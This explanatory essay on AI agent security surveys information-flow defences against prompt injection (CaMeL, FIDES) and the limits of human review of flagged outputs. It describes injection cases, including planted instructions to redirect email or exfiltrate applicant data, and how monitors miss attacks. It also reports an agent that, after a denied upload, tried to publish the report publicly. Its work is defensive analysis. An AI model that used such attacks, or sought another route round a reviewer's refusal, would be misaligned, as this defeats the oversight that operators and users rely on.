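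2. An interpreter runs the first line and labels the notes with their source. Colleagues can edit the notes, so they count as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns "bob@example.com". The interpreter labels this value as derived from the notes.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter applies a policy to the labels. The policy might accept only recipients from the user's request or contact list. This address comes from the notes, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

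Suppose someone adds a line to the notes telling AI assistants to use mallory@example.com. The quarantined model may return that address, but the program still has the same three steps, so the line can't make the assistant delete files or forward the mailbox. The policy stops the false address for the same reason it stopped the true one. It doesn't detect the attack, and the user still has to notice that the address is wrong.

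A policy based on readers would work better here, since CaMeL's labels also list who may read each value. If the contract's list includes Bob but not Mallory, the interpreter can send the contract to Bob without asking and refuse to send it to Mallory. This works because the list does not depend on the notes.

Some of these checks can run even earlier. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) check a nearly identical program before any of it runs. A model checker searches all paths through the program, finds the one on which a message goes to an untrusted recipient, and returns that path to the planner, which writes a new program. This method covers 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies they tried to reproduce. The other six depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file.

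### Labels on derived values

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, and gives exact rules for combining labels. Only people who may read both inputs may read the result, and everyone who could have written either input counts as a possible writer of the result. If accounts and purchasing may read an invoice, and purchasing and legal may read a contract, only purchasing may read a summary of the two. By default, a model's reply inherits the labels of everything in its context, because nobody can tell reliably which parts the model used.

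CaMeL and FIDES label values by source and permitted readers, and a quarantine could use the same mechanism to record failed checks. When the record for invoice 1042 fails its sum condition, the harness would add "invoice 1042, sum unresolved" to its label, and everything computed from the record afterwards would inherit that note. If the error is discovered only later, the harness can search for every value whose label includes invoice 1042. It might find the day's total, a cash forecast and a draft email to the vendor, then withhold all three and recalculate the total without the invoice. This search requires labels that identify individual records from the start, since a plain "untrusted" label would apply to every invoice.

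A text search for "880" would probably miss the forecast, because the forecast contains a different number. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace information in agents, draws the same distinction between what an output contains and what influenced it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that lists the records that have entered an agent's context. Before sensitive text goes to an unknown recipient, the system gives the full records to a checker, so the checker can look for paraphrases and coded references as well as exact copies.

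### Where labels get lost

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. In a variant of their example, a program sets "large invoice" to false, then changes it to true if the total exceeds 1,000. If the total is 880, the change never runs, so CaMeL does not label the variable even though its value depends on the total. If the total should have been 1,880, "large invoice" is wrong, but a search for everything derived from the record will miss it.

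They also found a leak in CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on secret data, so each retry can reveal one yes-or-no fact, and enough retries can reveal the whole secret.

Labels can also disappear when one agent calls another, much as a diagnostic message came to be treated as data at a handoff on Flight 501. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave three agents separate CaMeL protection and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator both treated this instruction as data. But the orchestrator put the summary, including the instruction, into its message to the notification agent, which treated the orchestrator as its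 user. The notification agent's planner therefore treated the instruction as a user request and added the email to its plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels travel with the data. They tested five models with 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Most of the attacks that succeeded without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to it might succeed.

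### Who may remove a label

These labels come from information-flow control, an older branch of computer security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the two ways to relax them. Declassification lets a program release selected secret information, and endorsement lets it treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Releasing a failed output from quarantine is a kind of endorsement.

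The suspect data must not influence the decision to endorse it, or an attacker could use the data to request the label's removal. The decision therefore falls mainly to a person who checks the value against other evidence or to a rule written in advance. Willison doubts that users will check carefully if the system asks them often.

Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues built, uses the second approach. Its planner writes any endorsements into the program before the agent reads outside data. Removing the endorsements reduced completed runs on a set of banking tasks from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. With endorsements, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planner had endorsed the file because the agent needed it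 to carry out the user's request. A planner can also endorse too much, so the harness should limit what the planner may endorse.

Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept a yes or no that the quarantined model extracted from untrusted text, because one bit can't hold an instruction. They left this feature out of their main tests. The rule also needs a limit on the number of answers, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰). Even a single answer can do harm if the question is whether the customer approved a payment.

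An endorsement should remove only the doubt that the reviewer has resolved. Confirming that an address is Bob's doesn't show that Bob may read the contract, and confirming an invoice's total doesn't make an unknown vendor number valid. The harness then has to update any values derived from the endorsed one. If the reviewer confirms an invoice total of 880 euros, the harness can remove that doubt from the day's total too. If the reviewer changes the figure to 800, the harness has to recalculate the day's total.

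### Why labels spread until little is usable

Combining values can add restrictions, and nothing removes them automatically. Suppose 1% of a company's records are suspect at any time. A figure based on 20 records has an 18% chance of including at least one suspect record (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a figure based on 100 records has a 63% chance. Monthly totals would nearly always be suspect, even if most of the errors were a few cents. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this spread, called label creep, can make agents unusable without safe rules for removing labels.

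In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep in teams of agents that each remember what they have seen. Labels spread further when messages passed through intermediaries. They measured the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, this share was about 5 percentage points higher when messages went through a central orchestrator than when the team had only the direct links the task needed.

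Adding agents also slowed the spread, because each agent's separate memory confines the labels. But if every agent can talk to every other, 5 agents have 10 links to monitor and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents helped too. None of these layouts stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to remove labels. The simulation used no language models and counted labelled calls, not blocked ones, so it does not show how many real tasks would fail.

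FIDES slows label creep by hiding any tool result that would add a restriction to the conversation. It stores the result as a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then pass the value to a permitted tool without adding the restriction to its own context.

### What the protection costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for these systems, has 97 tasks across office work, travel, banking and Slack. It plants hostile instructions in the data the agent reads. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, undefended agents completed 23% to 89% of the tasks, depending on the model.

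Independent reruns of CaMeL gave lower scores. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's competing system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of 97. In 22 of the 48 failures, no policy blocked the program, but it did not do what the user wanted. A better planner would probably complete some of these tasks.

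Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policies, using two models. Without policies, it completed 66 of 96 runs, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With policies, it completed 36 of 96 runs, and none of 588 attacks succeeded. Fixing the program in advance therefore provided nearly all the protection, while adding the policies reduced the number of completed runs by almost half.

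This comparison probably undervalues the policies. About two-thirds of the banking attacks needed tools or files that the user's task would never involve, so a fixed program blocks them even without policies. An attacker who knew the design would instead try to change a recipient or an amount, which only a policy can stop.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES decides on each step as it goes. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there were no attacks. The last row gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on data the agent has not yet read, such as a file with payment instructions.

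| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| Share of tasks whose steps depend on data | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

The second row shows label creep in practice. Once the ordinary agent has read untrusted text, its whole conversation is untrusted, and the policies block most banking and Slack tools. Many travel tools may run on untrusted data, so the policies barely affect travel tasks. FIDES recovers part of the loss elsewhere but does worse on travel because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger model, its travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Excluding cases that Costa and colleagues found had been misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without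 policies and none against FIDES with them.

The choice of policy matters as much as the labels. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a different system completed 33.2% of the tasks under the FIDES policy. A policy with separate rules for individual actions and arguments raised this to 62.5%, compared with 83.7% for the benchmark's built-in defence alone. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that a planner that takes the policies into account completes more tasks and needs less human approval than one that doesn't.

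The protection also requires more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reported a token overhead of 1.88 times for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES, which resends the whole history to the planner at every step.

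Both designs have reached products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Google says the Chrome component that checks planned actions draws partly on the dual-model pattern and CaMeL. That component is itself a model, so it doesn't give the same kind of guarantee as a policy in code.

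### A trusted source can be wrong

A label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. If someone mistyped a bank account in the company's vendor register, the account still has a trusted label and the payment goes through. The total on a vendor's PDF is untrusted even when it is correct. A policy that allowed only trusted amounts would block every invoice, so the pipeline needs an endorsement rule, such as requiring the total to match the purchase order. That rule is an ordinary meaning check, and the labels ensure that no total reaches the payment tool without passing it.

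| Failure | Does the design contain it? |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice asks for a second payment | Yes, because the program has no such step |
| Hidden text changes the bank account | Yes, if a policy requires the account to come from the register |
| Other components have already used a bad record | Partly: labels can find derived values inside the system, but not recall a sent email |
| The model reads 1,250 euros as 1,520 | Only if the endorsement rule compares the total with other evidence |
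| The vendor register contains a wrong account | No, because the source is trusted |
| The planner misunderstands the user and pays the wrong invoice | No, because the program comes from a trusted request |

The limited protection against the planner's own mistakes is a serious gap. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* advises designers to assume that a model's mistake can cause any action a user could request. A policy limits these mistakes only where it happens to forbid the resulting action.

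Hiding data from the planner can also cause mistakes. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on industrial maintenance tasks, some agents returned data for a similar machine or period when they could not find data for the one requested. The calling agent's program sometimes continued with the wrong data because its planner had written every step before the reply arrived.

In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the dates and amounts but hid the descriptions, which were untrusted. The planner classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The benchmark counted this as a success. No policy forbade the change, because everything the planner had read was trusted.

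## Human reviewers as the destination for failed outputs

Many of the designs described so far leave the hardest cases to a person, who has to compare invoice 1042 with its PDF or decide whether an agent may trust an address. Hospitals have used a similar arrangement for decades. Their prescribing software checks each drug order, and if the order fails, the clinician decides whether to go ahead. Clinicians usually do, and they are often right, so it is hard to tell whether they reviewed the order carefully.

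### What happens when an allergy alert fires

At the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, a program compares each new drug order with the patient's recorded allergies. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), the program halts the order and displays a message if the drug is on the patient's allergy list, belongs to the same class as a listed drug (codeine for a patient with a morphine allergy), or shares a broader allergen group with one. The clinician then either accepts the alert or overrides it by choosing a reason from a menu, which lets the order proceed.

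Alerts about drug interactions work in much the same way. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, they describe the interaction and its possible harm, and often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug.

In an override, the person who wrote the failed order also releases it from quarantine. This can be reasonable, because a clinician has information about the patient that the program lacks.

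In 2023 the hospital's program issued 101,492 allergy alerts for 9,111 patients, and clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the drug after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the program could skip many of these alerts. They may be right, but the study counted doses, not reactions, and some of the earlier doses may have followed careless overrides.

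The override rate was almost as high, 98.5% of about 8,100 alerts, when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often anticipate a false alert and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default. The most common recorded reason, at 42.8%, was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", but given how physicians choose reasons, the log is weak evidence that anyone took precautions.

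### How many overrides are right

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. In many of them, pharmacists or physicians checked the overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines. The share of overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies, with ranges of 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for interaction alerts. Raters within a study agreed well, so most of the spread probably comes from differences between hospitals, alerts and criteria.

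Newer reviews of drug-drug interaction alerts have not narrowed the range. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports an average override rate of 79.8%, with inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%.

The override rate alone therefore isn't enough to judge the reviewers. If nine in ten alerts are irrelevant, a perfect clinician overrides 90% of alerts, while a careless one who dismisses them all, including the warnings of real danger, overrides 100%. An intensive-care study summarised by CRICO, a malpractice insurer, found that about four in five overrides were appropriate. The inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as the appropriate ones to be associated with harm from a drug.

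Researchers still dispute whether the alerts help patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. These were 50 of the 56 before-and-after or time-series studies but only 8 of the 13 randomised trials, which suggests that the weaker designs overstate the benefit. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) used stricter criteria and found eight studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions or deaths.

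### Fewer alerts, and alerts that are hard to dismiss

A hospital that wants clinicians to take alerts seriously can remove the unimportant ones. In a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, the software alerted physicians only to drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. High-risk combinations fell by 12% after statistical adjustment. Five of the units had previously used a broader set of alerts, and the others apparently had none, so the figure combines the effects of removing alerts and introducing them.

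Removing alerts does not necessarily lower the override rate. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports an average override rate of 90% across 16 studies, even after adjustments that greatly reduced the number of alerts.

The opposite approach is to make an alert harder to override. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, distinguishes a soft stop, which only warns, from a hard stop, which blocks the clinician's order. Its researchers tested a "nearly hard stop", which blocks the order unless the clinician certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs it. The alert concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely.

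The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to the existing procedure, which relied on a pharmacist. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the new alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But four patients who needed one of the drugs got it late, and the university's review board ended the trial after about six months. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days.

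Accounts differ on whether the alert harmed patients. Penn Medicine says the delays harmed none of the four patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes the lead researcher, Brian Strom, as saying the alert "actually hurt people".

The new alert fired 194 times and stopped about 85 more orders than the old procedure would have, with roughly one delay for every 21 extra orders stopped. Whether the benefit justifies the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the main measure did not capture. That measure also counts it as a success when a clinician fails to reorder a necessary drug. The hospitals later chose to have a pharmacist call about each such order, which takes more time than an alert but lets the pharmacist hear the reason for the order and approve it at once. About 300 patients a year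 still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

Reviewers receive many false alerts because good outputs far outnumber bad ones. Suppose a pipeline produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are bad, and a monitor catches 90% of the bad ones but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The review queue then holds 90 bad outputs and 495 good ones, so only about 15% of its items are real faults. The other ten bad outputs never enter the queue.

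| False alarm rate | Bad outputs in the queue | Good outputs in the queue | Share of real faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

As the model improves, a smaller share of the outputs sent to human reviewers are real faults. If only 0.1% of outputs are bad, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of good outputs will send reviewers about 9 bad outputs and 500 good ones for every 10,000 it checks, so fewer than one flagged output in 50 is a real fault.

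Hospital queues can be worse than the 15% in the example. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, about one drug order in ten set off an alert, and reviewers found only 28 of 382 sampled alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had chosen drugs whose alerts physicians often override, so the share among all alerts was probably higher.

A monitor with fewer false alarms usually misses more faults. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a classifier that screens the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. (The miss rates come from only 52 real cases.)

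With these rates, the first stage alone would send a reviewer 93 of the 100 bad outputs and 842 good ones. Both stages together would send 83 bad and 40 good. A reviewer with ten hours would have less than 40 seconds per item with the first stage alone and almost five minutes with both. If the extra time raised the share of faults the reviewer recognised from 50% to 80%, the reviewer would stop 66 faults instead of 47, so a monitor that misses more bad outputs can still make the whole system safer.

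### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents ask for permission before actions that could do damage, such as running a command outside the project folder. Anthropic's earlier post reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of these prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but it could also mean that 97% of the commands were fine. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model reviewing such requests for OpenAI's agent Codex approves about 99% of them, so a high rate can occur without reviewer fatigue. As with drug alerts, judging whether reviewers are paying attention also requires testing them on requests with known faults.

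In a study commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

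The testers were not risking their own code, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was making the classifier the default. The company also does not say how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Still, these weaknesses do not easily explain such a large gap.

The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so a person clicking through the same prompts would have added little. The testers also approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, so if a harness had quarantined those commands and sent them to the testers as ordinary prompts, they would have released 85% of them. A prompt that gave the classifier's reason might have worked better, but the study did not test that.

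Users also avoid prompts. In a survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them, and only three read them carefully. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. Users who get too many false alarms switch off the protection, as the designers of the F-16's collision system feared their pilots would.

A tighter boundary around the agent can remove most approval prompts. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted a user, but a model reviewed them instead, approving 713 and denying seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, so only three cases reached a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers who get too many routine requests to fix the boundary before they teach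 the reviewer to approve more.

### What a reviewer should see

A typical permission prompt is a poor basis for a decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Claude Code users reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. The difference suggests that people read proposals they can understand, though plans may simply need changes more often.

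For invoice 1042, the quarantine record already contains the failed condition and the PDF. The reviewer also needs to know what each choice will do:

- The consequence of release: the bank will send 880 euros today, and only the vendor can return it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone.
- The consequence of doing nothing: the payment stays on hold, and a second reviewer gets it on Thursday, five days before it is due.

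The screen should also show the failed output, but perhaps not at first. A reviewer who has just read "880" may look for 880 in the PDF, find it beside the word "total" and miss a line item that the model left out. Reviewers form an independent reading if they have to type in the line items and total from the PDF before seeing the model's record. This takes longer, so it suits a short queue.

The best evidence for hiding part of the output comes from a model acting as the reviewer. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. It performed worse when Anthropic included them, partly, the company thinks, because the agent's account of an action influenced the verdict. People may react differently, but it takes little effort to hide the agent's justification until the reviewer has seen the evidence. *Do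 User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) similarly uses prompts that describe the action without recommending approval.

A reviewer's refusal also has to block other ways of achieving the same effect, not just the refused command. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another way after a denial. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public site, and a classifier stopped it. If a reviewer refuses the payment for invoice 1042, the gate should block every payment for that invoice until someone resolves the discrepancy.

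### When nobody answers

Every review needs a time limit and a default outcome if that limit passes. If expired items are approved by default, the gate fails open whenever reviewers fall too far behind. Suppose the 585 items in the example arrive every day and reviewers can handle 400. In the long run, 185 items a day expire unread, and if they are typical of the queue, about 28 of them are bad. An attacker could get a bad output released by flooding the queue.

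Coding agents usually treat a lack of response from the user as a refusal. If Claude Code's classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the program asks the user what to do, or ends the process if it is running without a user. This is sensible for software because someone can restart the task. In a hospital, it would repeat the mistake of the nearly hard stop, because a sick patient cannot wait days for an antibiotic.

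The default should follow the same comparison of losses as the cost rule for Cloudflare's services, with the delay included. That loss often grows with time, so the default may need to change as the deadline approaches:

| What is waiting | If the first reviewer does not answer | If still nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| A payment of 880 euros, due in two weeks | A second reviewer gets it well before the due date | The payment stays on hold, and the vendor gets a message about the delay |
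| An urgent antibiotic order with an interaction alert | A pharmacist calls the doctor within minutes | Another doctor on duty decides |
| A daily total that includes a disputed invoice | The total goes out without the invoice and lists it as missing | The same |
| A command that deletes a customer's data | The request expires | The agent stops and reports that the task is unfinished |

No automatic answer is safe for the antibiotic, because giving it and withholding it can both cause serious harm. The hospital must therefore always have a reviewer available, which limits how many such orders it can send to review.

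### A necessary safeguard or a formality

The case for having a person release an output is strongest when nobody can undo the resulting action. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* states that everyday actions should run freely and higher-risk ones should stop for review. Despite its own results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Automated reviewers also fail. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's automated reviewer into approving commands.

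A person can also have information that the monitor lacks. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. One user, for instance, had said "Clean up the PR" without mentioning overwriting the project's history. The user could immediately say whether they had agreed to that, just as a clerk can phone the vendor about the missing 80 euros.

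*The human in the loop illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, argues, by contrast, from Anthropic's 93% figure that the person in the loop is not a meaningful control. If reviewers caught 13.6% of the faults in the example queue, they would read 585 items to stop 12 bad outputs, and 88 of the original 100 would still get through.

Such a review can still be useful to the system's builder, because it shifts the blame to the reviewer. After an override, the hospital's log contains a warning and a clinician's decision to ignore it. If the patient comes to harm, the clinician gets the blame, even if the warning was one of hundreds that week. This gives the builder a reason to send too many alerts, since the builder is at fault for a missing alert, while an unnecessary one only takes up someone else's time. The same could happen to a clerk who has to approve several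 hundred invoices a day.

The blame argument is convincing where reviewers have no time, no access to the source or no real power to refuse. It is much weaker for the three Codex actions in 10,000 that reached a user. An operator can find out which case applies by occasionally placing known bad outputs in the queue, with release disabled for those items, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch few, the operator should shorten the queue or withhold the outputs by default, and not count the reviewers' approval as a safeguard.
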